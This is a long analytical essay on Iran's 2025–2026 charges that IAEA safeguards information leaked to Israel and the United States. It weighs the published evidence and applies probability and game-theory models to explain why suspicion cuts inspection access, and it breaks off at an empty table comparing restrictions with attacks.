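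US Central Command, which directs American forces in the Middle East, shared the offer on X the same day, according to Hindustan Times' *US offers reward up to $20 million for Iran's nuclear program information*. This made the offer look considerably more threatening from Tehran, because a military command at war with Iran could use information about where a scientist works to target him. A diplomatic service might want the same information to impose sanctions on him or persuade him to defect.

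The terms match the definition of targeting information almost point by point, and they extend to people's movements, which safeguards records hardly touch.

But the same information could serve verification. Someone who reported where Iran had moved its enriched uranium would answer the question the Agency has been asking since June 2025. The State Department cited the inspectors' absence as part of its case and noted that the Agency had lost continuity of knowledge about Iran's centrifuges. In effect, the United States was offering to pay informants for some of the information that inspectors used to gather for free. An informant's report goes to only one government, though, while the Agency reports to all the members of the Board.

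Nothing in the reported terms of the US reward excludes Agency staff. Agence France-Presse noted in Deccan Chronicle's *US Offers $20 Million Reward for Info on Iran's Nuclear Programme* (2026) that the offer gave no specific parameters for what information would earn the money. An employee who sold a file would break the Agency's Statute, but $20 million is a large inducement, and Iran could reasonably worry about it even if it didn't believe anyone had accepted yet. Iranians are more likely informants, though, because they know where equipment and people are now, while inspectors' knowledge of the bombed plants dates from before the bombing. The offer of relocation also seems aimed at people inside Iran.

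### Araghchi's letter

Araghchi wrote on 10 November to the UN Secretary-General, the president of the Security Council and Grossi. He called the offer "repugnant and regrettable" and asked all three to condemn it explicitly.

Mehr News' *Araghchi urges UN, IAEA to condemn U.S. nuclear bounty* gives the fullest account of his reasoning. He argued that the offer encouraged espionage and the targeting of scientists. He said that a public request for confidential facts about facilities under safeguards raised serious questions about the reliability of the safeguards system, and that nobody could expect Iran to apply safeguards normally while its plants, staff and sensitive information were exposed to assassination, sabotage and attack. He also warned that others could misuse safeguards information for purposes contrary to verification, but in Mehr's account he did not claim that this had already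 happened. He was more careful on this point in the letter than Eslami had been in his interview five days earlier.

Araghchi asked three further things of Grossi:

- to reaffirm that the Agency's safeguards work was confidential, impartial and independent;
- to take all necessary measures within his mandate to prevent the disclosure or misuse of safeguards information, with particular attention to the safety of scientists and staff;
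- to bring the matter to the Board and consider "necessary institutional measures".

These requests address the problem of leaks more directly than anything in the suspension law of 2025, and Grossi could act on all of them. His reply of 12 November promised strict confidentiality, which partly met the first request. The third was vaguer, since Araghchi did not explain what an institutional measure might be. Iran had been more specific in 2021, when it asked for a standing commission on confidentiality.

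### What the Agency can no longer verify

Grossi's quarterly report went to member states on 13 November. The Associated Press saw the report and described it in the Los Angeles Times article *Iran tells U.N. nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026). Iran had told the Agency that talks on resuming inspections could not go ahead while the American president was making "persistent, explicit, and public threats" to attack again. It also promised to resume full safeguards once legal and actual conditions allowed. The table shows what the Agency knew at that point.

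| Subject | Last firm information | November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Uranium enriched to 60 per cent | An estimated 440.9 kilograms on 13 June 2025 | The Agency cannot confirm its condition or location |
| Low-enriched uranium | 8,599.6 kilograms | The Agency cannot confirm its location |
| Bombed plants at Fordow, Natanz and Isfahan | Regular inspections until June 2025 | No access, and no report from Iran on their status |
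| New enrichment plant at Isfahan | Iran declared it on 12 June 2025 | No visit and no design information; the Agency does not know its exact location or whether it holds nuclear material |
| Bushehr power plant | Runs on Russian fuel enriched to 4.5 per cent | Inspectors still visit |

The figure of 440.9 kilograms is the Agency's estimate of Iran's uranium stockpile on the day the bombing began, although the Associated Press, as carried in Daily Excelsior's *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed*, wrote that Iran "maintains" that amount. The Agency cannot tell whether the uranium has stayed where it was since then, whether the strikes buried some of it, or whether Iran moved it. By mid-November 2026 the Agency had missed about seventeen of its monthly checks. It told member states that it could not rule out diversion.

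Inspectors were at Bushehr from 12 to 15 September. Iran's foreign ministry spokesman, Esmail Baghaei, said on 9 November that they had been there again a few days earlier. Inspectors had also visited the Tehran Research Reactor and other undamaged plants in autumn 2025, which the Associated Press overlooked when it called Bushehr the only facility inspected since June 2025. Reuters said more cautiously that Bushehr was the only site inspected in the latest quarter. Access had therefore shrunk during 2026 even at plants that had not been bombed in 2025.

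Grossi encouraged Iran to consider "technical and gradual measures" to let inspectors return, and hoped these might build confidence for a wider agreement. He said the Agency could resume work at short notice.

### An argument that needs no spy

On 18 November, the day before the Board discussed Iran, the Iranian government sent member states a statement with a new version of its objection. It argued that there was no "solid guarantee" that inspection findings would not be used for further attacks, because the United States, as a Board member, "will inevitably be informed of" them. It also cited the reward for nuclear information.

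The argument is that safeguards can expose a target even when they work as intended. Suppose that Iran admits inspectors to the tunnels at Isfahan and they find 300 kilograms of the missing uranium. Their notes go to Vienna, and no employee leaks them. But the Board has been asking for a year and a half what became of this material, so Grossi reports that inspectors have found most of it and identifies the site. The United States is at war with Iran and has talked openly of bombing the nuclear sites again. Its delegation reads the report, and Washington learns which site to bomb.

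Iran's earlier charges about spies among the inspectors, misused cameras at Karaj and secrets relayed by Grossi all alleged wrongdoing, and Iran never published evidence that established any of them. The statement of 18 November does not depend on such evidence, because nobody disputes that the United States sits on the Board, that it is fighting Iran, or that its president has threatened new strikes. Only the prediction about what the United States would do with the information is uncertain.

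A promise of confidentiality does not answer this argument, because Article 5 surely lets the Agency tell the Board the amount and location of the missing uranium. Grossi could fully keep his promise of 12 November and the United States would still learn both.

Abbasi-Davani made nearly the same argument in 2012, when he complained that saboteurs could see the effects of their work in the Agency's accurate figures. But no government admitted to the sabotage then, so Iran could only guess which reader of the reports was using them. The United States was already on the Board when Iran accepted daily access to its enrichment plants under the 2015 deal, and Iran did not then treat American membership as a reason to keep inspectors out. The argument became much stronger in June 2025, when the United States, which receives the reports as a Board member, openly bombed Fordow, Natanz and Isfahan.

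At most Iranian sites, however, the reports to the Board would add little to what satellites show. The missing uranium is an exception because its location is secret, and a single sentence naming the right building could reveal it. Iran's objection is therefore strongest at the places the Agency most needs to inspect, and much weaker at a laboratory in Tehran that inspectors visited in 2025 and whose address is publicly known.

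Bushehr fits this pattern. Iran allows inspections there even though the results go to the same Board, and an attacker would learn almost nothing from a report on Russian fuel in a large above-ground reactor. But a government that was hiding uranium for a weapon, or withholding access to trade for sanctions relief, would also keep inspectors out of Isfahan and let them into Bushehr, so Iran's choice of sites does not establish its motive.

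The Agency may also be able to tell the Board less. It could, for example, report that it had accounted for all the material without naming the site. In its statement, Iran asked for an end to the attacks and threats, which it called the "root causes" of the problem. It does not appear to have proposed telling the Board less.

### The reply of 19 November and Iran's next condition

The United States, Britain, France and Germany answered in a joint statement to the Board on 19 November. They said the Agency had lacked continuity of knowledge of the highly enriched uranium for a year and a half, and accused Iran of a "stonewalling strategy". Citing Grossi, they argued that no technical reason prevented inspectors from entering the damaged facilities and that they had long been ready to return.

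This did not address Iran's objection. In its statement the day before, Iran had asked what the United States would do with the findings. It had not argued that the ruins were too dangerous to enter or that inspectors lacked equipment. The joint statement, as Reuters reported it, gave no assurance about how the findings would be used, although the United States was one of the four governments and could have offered one. Tehran might well have dismissed an American promise not to use inspection results in planning attacks, but such a promise would at least have addressed the objection. Iran's ambassador in Vienna, Reza Najafi, replied that holding Iran responsible reversed cause and effect and blamed the victim, according to Press TV's *Iran rejects unlimited IAEA inspections amid continued military threats* (2026).

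Eslami set a different condition ten days later, at an exhibition in Tehran on 29 November. He said the Agency could not demand inspections of sites under threat or attack while it was unwilling to condemn the strikes on them. Savage Minds also reports that he said Iran had no problem readmitting inspectors to all its facilities, as before the war, and that the suspension was a wartime security measure unrelated to secrecy.

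The demand for a condemnation dates from Eslami's letters of June 2025 and has little to do with information, since the United States would still receive Grossi's next report if he condemned the strikes. Within 24 days, Iranian officials had given three reasons for distrust or refusal: that Grossi was passing on secrets, that the Board would lawfully pass on findings, and that the Agency had not condemned the bombing. Iran may hold all three grievances at once, but only the second would explain why even an honest and discreet Agency should stay away from the uranium.

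Eslami also said that all Iran's nuclear facilities had been under the Agency's supervision, and that Iran had built some of them underground because of American and Israeli threats, according to The Times of Israel's *Iran says UN watchdog cannot demand inspections without condemning strikes* (2026). The threats were real, but the claim about supervision was not true of the new enrichment plant at Isfahan, which no inspector has yet visited.

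## Does the evidence show that inspection data reached Israel?

Israel can lawfully read some inspection data because it is a member state of the Agency, and the Director General's reports go to member states. Iran's more serious charge concerns details those reports largely leave out, such as plant layouts, scientists' names and what an inspector noticed in a particular hall. Nobody has published evidence that an inspector or a Director General gave Israel such details. Confidential Agency papers have leaked in other ways, but in the most serious case on record, the Agency says they went to Iran.

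Iranian statements often combine several different claims. In a July 2025 interview, Nabavian spoke of chips in inspectors' shoes, of Grossi giving Iran's reports to Israel, and of confidential reports appearing in newspapers. These claims need different kinds of proof, and evidence for one may not support the others.

| Claim | Evidence that would establish it |
|---|---|
| An inspector spied | A named inspector, with a device, payment, message or credible confession that connects him or her with a foreign service |
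| The Agency's leadership passed data on | A confidential document in foreign hands, with proof that a senior official sent it |
| Data leaked through member states, the press or hackers | The leaked document, or the findings of an investigation |
| An attack depended on leaked data | A detail of the attack that the attackers could have learned only from the Agency's records |

It is especially hard to prove that an attack depended on the Agency's data, because attackers can usually learn the same fact in several ways. An attack that repeated an error in the Agency's records would be stronger evidence. Suppose Iran had told the Agency that a workshop was in the north wing of a building when it was in the south wing. If a bomb aimed at the workshop then hit the north wing, the attackers had probably seen the declaration or a copy of it. Iran has not described any case like this.

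### Did an inspector spy?

Iran has never published an inspector's name together with evidence that the inspector worked for a foreign intelligence service. Moslehi named nobody in 2010, and Nabavian did not produce the chips. In a June 2025 note circulated by the IAEA, Iran said it had removed some experienced inspectors because they came from the three European states that had acted against it on the Board, and it could not be expected to place full confidence in them. In the note, Iran based its distrust on the inspectors' nationality and did not accuse them of any particular act.

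Iran's most concrete accusation against an individual inspector concerned explosives rather than information. In late October 2019, guards stopped the inspector at the entrance to Natanz because, by Iran's account, a detector had reacted to traces of explosive nitrates. Iran cancelled her accreditation, and the Agency said it disagreed with Iran's description of the incident, Reuters reported at the time. Such traces, if Iran was right about them, would suggest sabotage or accidental contamination rather than espionage.

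*Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) lists precautions that states have used in arms control, including examining inspectors' equipment when it arrives and escorting inspectors throughout their visits. Such precautions make some kinds of spying harder, such as smuggling a transmitter into an enrichment hall, but they cannot stop an inspector from remembering details such as where the power cables run.

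Iran's failure to produce evidence does not prove that every inspector was honest, because a careful spy would leave little. In early 1999, the American press reported that American intelligence had used UNSCOM, the UN commission that searched for banned weapons, to eavesdrop on Iraqi communications. That precedent makes Iran's suspicion reasonable, but it is not evidence of what IAEA inspectors did in Iran.

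### What a coincidence of dates can prove

Iran has relied heavily on timing in its case against inspectors. An inspector asked to enter Fordow the morning after someone cut its power lines, and Ahmadi Roshan died soon after he had reportedly met inspectors. Such timing is weaker evidence if inspectors visit often, because some visits would then fall close to such events by chance.

The following example is illustrative, and its visiting rates are invented. Suppose that inspectors visit a site at random, once a week on average, and that someone attacks the site for reasons unconnected with them. The chance that no inspector came in the seven days before the attack is e^(−1), or about 37 per cent, where e is a mathematical constant of about 2.718. The chance of at least one visit is therefore:

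1 − e^(−1) ≈ 63 per cent

If inspectors come only once every three months, or about one-thirteenth of a visit a week, the chance is much lower:

1 − e^(−1/13) ≈ 7 per cent

Even if every inspector was innocent, most attacks on a site inspected weekly would follow a recent inspection, but the same timing would be surprising at a site inspected quarterly.

A likelihood ratio measures the difference by comparing how probable the evidence would be if the accusation were true with how probable it would be if the accusation were false. If an inspector who was helping the attackers would certainly have visited in the week before the attack, a visit that week is about 1.6 times as likely under a true accusation as under a false one at the site with weekly visits (100% versus 63%). At the site with quarterly visits, it is about 13.5 times as likely.

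The probability that an inspector helped depends on both the ratio and how plausible the accusation was to begin with. Someone who thought there was a 1 per cent chance that an inspector had helped should raise that estimate to about 1.6 per cent after learning of a visit to the busy site, or to about 12 per cent after learning of a visit to the quiet one. A visit to the quiet site would justify an investigation, but the inspector would probably still be innocent.

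Iran's own figures suggest that inspectors visited its main plants often. In the same June 2025 note, Iran pointed out that the Agency had carried out 493 inspections in the country in 2024, more than nine a week, and that 21 of its facilities were under safeguards. If inspectors had spread their visits evenly, each facility would have had one about every fifteen days, and the chance of a visit in any given week would have been about 36 per cent. They went to the enrichment plants much more often than to the smaller sites, so the chance at Natanz or Fordow was higher. Iran quoted these figures to show its cooperation, but at that rate nearly every attack on its nuclear programme would have come within a week after an inspection somewhere in the country.

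A shorter interval between an attack and a visit is stronger evidence. At one visit a week, the chance that an inspector happens to arrive within a day after an attack is about 13 per cent, which gives a likelihood ratio of about 7.5. But officials are likely to mention the attacks that came close to a visit and omit the rest. If there were ten attacks on such sites, the chance that an inspector arrived within a day after at least one of them would be about 76 per cent, so anyone judging a single striking case needs to know how many other attacks there were.

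Many inspections follow the plant's stocktaking calendar rather than a random schedule, and an attacker might wait for foreign inspectors to leave to avoid killing them. Attacks would then come soon after visits even if no inspector had helped. A fair test would compare the dates of all known attacks and all visits to see whether visits were unusually frequent around the attacks. Iran and the Agency both have the records to do this, but neither is known to have published such a comparison.

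### Did the Agency's leaders pass data on?

Iran's evidence against Amano and Grossi consists mostly of their contacts with Israel. For example, captured papers that an Iranian website published in June 2025 showed Grossi in routine correspondence with Israel's ambassador. The Agency monitors Israel's Soreq research centre under a limited agreement, though it has no access to the reactor at Dimona, as the American television station WAVY reported. A Director General would therefore write to and visit Israeli officials on ordinary business even if he never mentioned Iran.

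To prove its charge, Iran would have to produce a document. Eslami did not identify one when he accused Grossi of passing on information, and the letters and lists of scientists that Fars described in June 2025 have not appeared. Even a genuine Iranian letter in an Israeli file would not be enough, since Israel could have stolen it from Vienna, another government or Tehran. Iran would also need to show who sent it, for instance with a covering message or a computer log.

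Iran's fullest formal complaint about confidentiality contains no claim that anyone at the IAEA had given information to Israel. Gharibabadi made the complaint in a letter to Grossi in February 2021, ten weeks after Fakhrizadeh's killing, and the IAEA then published it. He listed four areas of concern and thirteen requests, and argued that disclosures had brought security threats to Iran. He complained about detailed reports, the press, careless distribution and former staff. He even asked Grossi to brief Iran on how the IAEA protects its information and to arrange for an Iranian delegation to visit.

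Gharibabadi was writing specifically about leaks, just after the assassination of Iran's best-known nuclear scientist. If Iran had evidence that the Agency's leaders were helping Israel, this letter was the natural place to mention it. He may still have left out a suspicion that he could not prove, and diplomats sometimes address requests to people they distrust.

### Leaks to the press and former officials

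Iran's complaint that restricted documents reach journalists is much better supported. On 31 May 2025 the Agency sent member states a confidential 22-page report on Iran, and the Associated Press saw it in time for a story that Fortune (2025) published the same day. In early December 2020 Reuters obtained a confidential report on Iran's plan to install three more cascades of IR-2m centrifuges at Natanz. Gharibabadi protested at once, according to Press TV's *Iran urges IAEA to ensure confidentiality of safeguards info* (2020).

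Iran's letters to the Agency also leak. In February 2026 a Newsday article quoted a confidential Agency report, including its quotation from a letter of 2 February in which Iran called normal safeguards "legally untenable and materially impracticable". Iran considers such correspondence confidential in both directions, Gharibabadi said in Asharq Al-Awsat's *Iran Vows Legal Action over IAEA Confidential Report Leak*. By October 2021 Kamalvandi was complaining that the release of Iran's confidential information had become routine. He threatened that Iran would review its dealings with the Agency if the releases continued, but said work under the safeguards agreement would go on, according to IRNA's *Iran urges IAEA to halt disclosure about confidential information* (2021).

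These leaks are real, and the Agency has not stopped them. But they do little to support the charge about Israel, which could read the same reports through its own diplomats. They also do not show that Agency staff broke the rules. Journalists do not name their sources, and in his letter Gharibabadi himself blames either the GovAtom website or member states with access to it.

The leak of December 2020 was the one most closely followed by an attack. Saboteurs struck the main enrichment plant at Natanz about four months later. Reuters had reported that Iran intended to add advanced centrifuges at Natanz, which might have made the site a more attractive target. According to Press TV, the leaked report gave the number and type of the centrifuges. An attacker would still have had to find out how to get into the plant and what to damage there.

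Gharibabadi also wrote that Iran had complained repeatedly about Olli Heinonen, the Agency's former Deputy Director General for Safeguards. He asked for a prompt investigation, including into whether former officials could still use GovAtom. Heinonen had been in a position to know a great deal about Iran, but the letter does not describe anything he disclosed, so a reader cannot tell whether he had revealed secrets or commented as an expert on reports already in the newspapers.

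### The hackers of 2012

In November 2012 a group calling itself Parastoo published data from an IAEA computer. The data included the contact details of more than 100 scientists, according to DW's *Hackers steal atomic contacts* (2012). Agency spokeswoman Gill Tudor said the hackers had stolen it from an old server that the Agency had shut down some time before.

Amano said the theft had happened several months earlier and he did not believe the hackers had obtained safeguards information. Within hours, Parastoo claimed to have more, including confidential documents, satellite images and official letters from one of the Agency's newer servers. Reuters could not verify this material, according to its report in The Forward, *Hackers Claim To Have ‘Confidential’ IAEA Information*. Mark Hibbs, a nuclear expert at the Carnegie Endowment, told Reuters it was not obvious that the satellite pictures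 contained confidential Agency data.

The published names had little to do with inspections. Jeffrey Lewis, an arms control researcher, looked up some of the people on the list and concluded that they worked with a unit that keeps databases on atomic and molecular physics, mainly for fusion research. In Arms Control Wonk's *IAEA Hacking* (2012), he also quoted the hackers' threat to publish the whereabouts and personal details of everyone on the list unless they signed a petition for an investigation of Israel's reactor at Dimona.

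Nobody has established who the hackers were, and their Persian name does not prove that they were Iranian. Their demands make it unlikely that they were working for Israel. The theft does show that outsiders could break into an Agency computer and that this could make people who worked with the Agency targets. Amano's assurance about safeguards data came from the hacked organisation itself. A more skilled intruder who wanted inspection files would have had good reason to keep the theft secret.

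### Iran's copies of Agency documents

The most serious breach on record involves Iran itself, which the IAEA accused in May 2025 of having obtained confidential papers. The papers included questions that the Agency planned to ask in upcoming inspections, according to the Institute for Science and International Security (2025), an American research group that is often critical of Iran. Someone who knows the questions in advance can prepare answers, move equipment or clean a room.

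The Agency did not explain how Iran had obtained the papers. An Agency employee spying for Iran may have handed them over, hackers may have taken them, or Iranian agents may have copied them from inspectors' luggage in Tehran.

Iran called the Agency's accusation slander and said the Agency had presented no proof. It said it would keep raising the matter until the Agency withdrew the accusation. Iran's objection is fair, because the Agency told member states that its evidence was conclusive but is not known to have published it. Iran's own accusations against inspectors also lack published proof.

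Naftali Bennett, then Israel's prime minister, had made a similar accusation three years earlier, on 31 May 2022. He said that Iran had stolen classified IAEA documents and used them to evade investigations, and he published some of the alleged documents. Al Arabiya reported that the published documents came from the archive Israel had seized in Tehran in 2018. Neither Iran nor the Agency immediately commented, though Iran had already called the archive a fabrication. Bennett's claim should be treated with caution because he was trying to discourage a new nuclear agreement at the time, but the Agency's 2025 finding makes it more credible. It is not clear whether the two accusations concern the same documents.

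If Bennett was telling the truth, some confidential Agency documents did reach Israel, but Israel took them from a warehouse in Tehran, where Iran was keeping them after stealing them from the Agency. This would also make it harder for Iran to prove a leak from Vienna in the future, because an Agency document found in an Israeli file could have come from Iran's stolen copy.

### The Agency's statement that nothing had leaked

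Baker's 2023 study gives an example of how the IAEA responded to states' fear that inspectors would steal industrial secrets. It quotes an Agency statement that there had "not been any substantiated case of such a disclosure" since 1970, and that no government under safeguards had complained of one. A reader might take this for the Agency's current record.

The statement comes from *The Evolution of IAEA Safeguards* (IAEA, 1998), which was published seven years before Iran's complaint of September 2005 and twelve years before the first killing, so it cannot count as evidence against Iran's charges. The part about complaints is also out of date, because Iran has since complained many times. According to the IAEA itself, at least one government has also obtained highly confidential safeguards documents since then.

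Even in 1998, the statement covered only what had been "substantiated". The Agency was describing its own record, which would not include a secret transfer that nobody discovered. The statement is still useful evidence that large-scale, visible leaks were rare in the Agency's first decades of inspecting under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, when it already handled a great deal of information about many countries.

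### Did the attackers need inspection data?

Israel seems to have had other sources for most of the information it needed for the attacks. Accounts of its operations describe several methods and come mainly from journalists who spoke to officials in Israel, the United States and Iran.

Apart from any inspection data, Israel's most important source of intelligence was the Iranians it recruited. Mossad reportedly recruited informants inside Iran's security services, and in 2022 Iranian officials acknowledged that it had deeply penetrated those services. In the war of June 2025, its agents reportedly assembled attack drones inside the country. The New York Times and Haaretz reported in July 2026 that Mossad had spent three years cultivating a former president, Mahmoud Ahmadinejad, although his office called the reports a fabrication. People with this kind of access could have supplied the names,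 habits and travel plans of scientists, which inspectors' records mostly do not contain.

In August 2025 Iran executed a nuclear scientist, Rouzbeh Vadi, for spying for Israel. The judiciary said he had passed on information about another nuclear scientist, whom Israel killed that June. Such convictions are weak evidence. Maziar Ebrahimi, who confessed on Iranian television in 2012 to taking part in the killings of scientists, later went free and told BBC Persian that interrogators had tortured him. But if the judiciary was right about Vadi, Israel learned about one of its victims from another Iranian scientist rather than from an inspector.

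Israel also located senior Iranian officials during the June war by tracking their bodyguards' mobile phones, the New York Times reported in August 2025. The newspaper also reported that Israeli planners began with a list of about 400 nuclear scientists and cut it to about 100, mainly using the archive Israel seized in 2018. That archive covered Iran's weapons research up to about 2003, so it would have shown who had worked on a bomb but could not have shown where those people were living more than twenty years later. Israel would have needed informants or phone tracking to find them.

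Satellite images provide much of the rest, at least for buildings above ground. They show where entrances are, as well as construction and traffic, and planners can compare images taken over several years.

Israel's other targets strengthen this explanation. Israel and the United States killed Supreme Leader Khamenei and the head of the Revolutionary Guards in the opening strikes of February 2026, and The New York Times reported that the CIA had helped locate a gathering of Iranian leaders. The IAEA keeps no records of the movements of Iran's leaders or generals, so intelligence services that could find them without its help did not depend on nuclear inspectors to find a physics professor.

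Iran's complaints about Israeli influence also suggest that information went from Israel to the IAEA. The Carnegie Endowment (2012) called Iran the most high-profile case of the IAEA using a lot of third-party information. In its June 2025 note, Iran said that the main conclusions of the IAEA's latest report came entirely from Israeli claims. If Israel told the IAEA about the old sites in that report, it already knew about them, though it could still have used inspection results to check its own intelligence.

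The published accounts also have weaknesses. Much of their detail comes from unnamed officials, who may exaggerate their service's reach. Israeli officials would certainly conceal an agent inside the IAEA if they had one, and stories about phones and recruited Iranians would make useful cover. The accounts show that Israel had enough other sources to carry out most of the attacks, but they cannot rule out that it also used inspection data.

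They also explain how Israel found people better than they explain how it learned about the insides of buildings. Inspectors know most about the interior of a plant and the damage left by sabotage, which are also what satellites show least. Eslami's claim about the test room at the fuel plant concerns this kind of information. Iran knows who worked in the building and can examine the ruins, so it is better placed than any outsider to find out whether an engineer or an inspector was the more likely source.

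## How suspicion reduces access, whether or not it is justified

Iran can refuse an inspector without proving a leak. Its leaders need only believe that the risk of admitting the inspector outweighs the benefit. That belief may come from a real leak or a misread coincidence, or they may only claim to hold it.

### The transparency–security trade-off

Access sufficient to verify compliance may also help an adversary attack. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) uses this transparency–security trade-off to explain why rivals seldom agree to limit arms, even though limits would spare them the expense of an arms race and inspections could in principle reveal any cheating.

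Coe and Vaynman's model has two states, one that could arm itself and one that fears it will. In each round, the fearful state either takes some costly action, such as an attack, or offers to settle their disputes. The other state decides whether to allow monitoring and whether to invest secretly in weapons. Monitoring makes the fearful state more likely to detect the investment. The key assumption is that monitoring may also improve the fearful state's prospects in a war, because inspectors might recruit sources or note targets. Coe and Vaynman leave out the cost of running inspections, which they consider small compared with the cost of weapons.

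If t is the chance that inspections reveal cheating, an agreement based on inspections is possible only at a level where:

minimum t that deters cheating ≤ t ≤ maximum t that is safe for the inspected state

Inspections must reveal enough to deter the inspected state from cheating, but not so much that the other state would rather attack than keep the agreement. Suppose, for illustration, that inspections need at least a 60 per cent chance of catching a violation to deter one, but that anything above 40 per cent exposes too many targets. No level of inspection would then suit both states, even though both would prefer an agreement to an arms race.

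The model also implies that two states can always reach an agreement if inspections reveal nothing of military use, however tempting it is to cheat, because the inspected state can then allow as much access as needed without endangering itself. In this theory, agreements fail because inspectors would also see militarily useful information.

Coe and Vaynman tested the theory on three periods. Iraq had suspended its banned weapons programmes by 1996 but kept obstructing UN inspectors. Most of the obstruction concerned Saddam Hussein's palaces and the Special Security Office, which both hid the weapons programmes and guarded Saddam. The United States was trying to overthrow him at the time, and the CIA had penetrated the inspection teams. Senior American officials took his obstruction as evidence that he had weapons to hide, and the United States invaded in 2003.

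Between the world wars, the great powers limited large warships, which spies could count in the shipyards. They did not limit armies or air forces, because those limits would have required inspections. Britain resisted inspections partly because inspectors would have seen how low its stocks of war material had fallen.

In the early 1980s the United States proposed "anytime anywhere" inspections of Soviet missile facilities, then realised it could not accept the same inspections at its own. In 1987 the two sides agreed on narrower inspections, including a sensor at a missile plant that could detect a banned missile without revealing details of the permitted ones.

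These cases fit the theory well, although Coe and Vaynman chose them and had to infer leaders' motives from the records. The Iraqi case is also ambiguous, because Iraq had concealed most of its biological weapons programme for years, which gave the Americans reasons for suspicion besides the refusals. The trade-off is often mild enough for states to accept. Baker notes that nearly all states have disclosed where their nuclear energy facilities are, and that the United States and the Soviet Union told each other the locations of their nuclear weapon bases. But each superpower could have answered an attack with nuclear weapons, which Iran cannot do.

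Coe and Vaynman applied their theory to the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran. The deal provided for close monitoring of reactors and centrifuge plants but none of military bases, where inspectors might have gathered targeting information. In 2019 they could reasonably describe the risk to Iran from inspections of the civilian plants as low. After the bombing of June 2025, Iran had reason to consider those inspections almost as dangerous as inspections of a military base.

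The model assumes that both states know exactly how much the inspections would help an attacker, so neither can be wrong about it. This assumption does not fit Iran's charges, because Iran has to guess how much inspections would help an attacker.

### How little suspicion it takes

The following model is illustrative, and its numbers are invented. B is the benefit a government expects from admitting inspectors, such as sanctions relief. L is what it would lose in an attack, and p is its belief that access will lead to one. It admits inspectors only if:

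B > p × L

If the benefit B is 10 and the loss L is 200, the government will tolerate a risk of up to 10 ÷ 200, or 5 per cent. A government that puts the risk at 3 per cent expects to lose 6 and gain 10, so it lets the inspectors in.

Then something ambiguous happens. Perhaps an inspector asks to visit a plant the morning after someone has sabotaged it. Suppose this is twice as likely if inspectors are leaking information as it is if they are not, and that a leak would certainly lead to an attack. The government should revise its belief as follows:

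(0.03 × 2) ÷ (0.03 × 2 + 0.97 × 1) ≈ 5.8 per cent

The expected loss is now almost 12, which is more than the benefit, so the government ends access. It has not proved that anyone leaked, and it still thinks there is a 94 per cent chance that nobody did.

Enough weaker coincidences can have the same effect. At a plant with weekly inspections, a visit in the week before an attack has a likelihood ratio of 1.6. One such visit would raise the 3 per cent belief to 4.7 per cent, and the inspectors could stay. A second would raise it to about 7 per cent, even if every inspector was honest.

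Access can also end without any new suspicion. If the government loses hope of sanctions relief and B falls to 5, the limit drops to 2.5 per cent, and a government that has always put the risk at 3 per cent will now refuse. Or it may think it can trade access later for something worth 4. Admitting inspectors now would forfeit that, leaving a net benefit of 6 and a limit of 3 per cent. Foreign governments see only the refusal, so they cannot tell whether Iran has become more afraid or is holding out for better terms.

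### Why the Agency cannot clear itself

In this model, a denial would not change the government's belief, because a guilty agency would issue one too. To change it, the Agency would have to show that none of its inspectors, analysts or former employees had passed on information, in documents or from memory. Computer logs might show who had opened a file, but not what that person told others about it.

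An investigation that finds nothing could reduce the government's suspicion, but how far depends on how likely it was to uncover a real leak. Suppose that chance is 50 per cent and the investigation never accuses the innocent. If it finds nothing, the government's belief that there was a leak falls from 5.8 per cent back to 3 per cent. With a 90 per cent chance, the belief falls to about 0.6 per cent, and it reaches zero only if the investigation was certain to uncover a real leak.

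These figures assume that Iran trusts the investigators. If Iranian officials think the Agency would hide a leak, they will expect a clean report whether or not anyone leaked, so a clean report will leave their belief at 5.8 per cent. The Agency could make the report more convincing by opening its files to Iran, but the files also contain other countries' secrets, tips from foreign intelligence services and plans for future inspections in Iran.

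The Agency came closest to clearing itself in the Karaj case, when it let Iranian officials examine a sample camera. There is no comparable way to examine what an inspector remembers.

A neutral agency could in principle remove the trade-off by telling the rival only whether the inspected state was complying, but Coe and Vaynman note that a state may fear its enemy has penetrated the agency, as the United States reportedly did with the UN inspectors in Iraq. Grossi can promise that the Agency will keep Iran's secrets, but he cannot be certain that no foreign service has recruited one of his staff.

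### How refusal increases the danger

Refusing inspectors may increase the danger that led a government to refuse them. With less access, the Agency loses continuity of knowledge. Foreign governments then assume the worst about what they cannot see, and threaten to attack. The threat gives the government that refused inspectors a stronger reason to keep them out.

In September 2026 Grossi told Bloomberg TV that the Agency was losing continuity as well as "institutional memory" of the Iranian programme, Jornal do Comércio reported. Inspectors can replace cameras and seals once they return, but those who knew the plants well may have moved on by then.

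Without inspectors, outsiders have to interpret signs from a distance. In February 2026, according to the Agency's report of 13 November, published in Persian by the Iranian news site Tabnak (2026), the Agency saw regular vehicle traffic in satellite images of the entrance to the Isfahan tunnels, where Iran had stored uranium enriched to 20 and 60 per cent. The vehicles might have belonged to guards or repair crews, or might have been taking the uranium away. The Agency asked to go in and check the uranium, but Iran refused, partly because the tunnels had been a target in 2025. Nothing in the report suggests that the traffic prompted the attack of 28 February, but inspectors could have removed one reason for alarm.

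The sequence was even clearer at Pickaxe Mountain, a tunnel complex the Agency has never inspected. In the same September interview, Grossi said there were signs of movement around the construction site, but he had no concrete information about what was happening there. Two months later Trump threatened to bomb the mountain over any such activity, and Iran cited his threats as a reason to refuse inspections. Iran had good reason to take them seriously. On 17 November, the day before Grossi addressed the Board, American aircraft struck a missile site on Iran's Qeshm Island, according to JNS's *IAEA chief says Iran hasn’t disclosed information on nuclear material* (2026).

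A government can break out of this loop if it realises that refusal is dangerous too. If q is its belief that refusing inspectors will lead to an attack, the condition for admitting them becomes:

B > (p − q) × L

With q at 2 per cent, the government in the earlier example would tolerate a 7 per cent risk from access, so it would not have expelled inspectors at 5.8 per cent. But Iran's experience in June 2025 probably lowered its tolerance for such risk. Inspectors had visited Fordow and Natanz shortly before the bombing, so Iranian leaders could easily conclude that admitting them gave no protection, even if they did not think inspectors had helped the attackers.

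### Are the charges a pretext?

Iran's critics can explain its restrictions on inspections without assuming that it fears leaks. Iran may be hiding nuclear work, or it may be withholding inspections to trade them for concessions. In either case, restrictions would probably follow disputes over sanctions and IAEA votes in Vienna, whereas restrictions driven by fear of leaks would probably follow attacks.

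The table compares the two explanations. Until 2025, it includes only attacks on nuclear scientists and declared nuclear sites, and after that it includes all fighting with Israel or the United States.

| Restriction | Latest attack | Latest diplomatic censure | Iran's stated reason |
|---|---|---|---|
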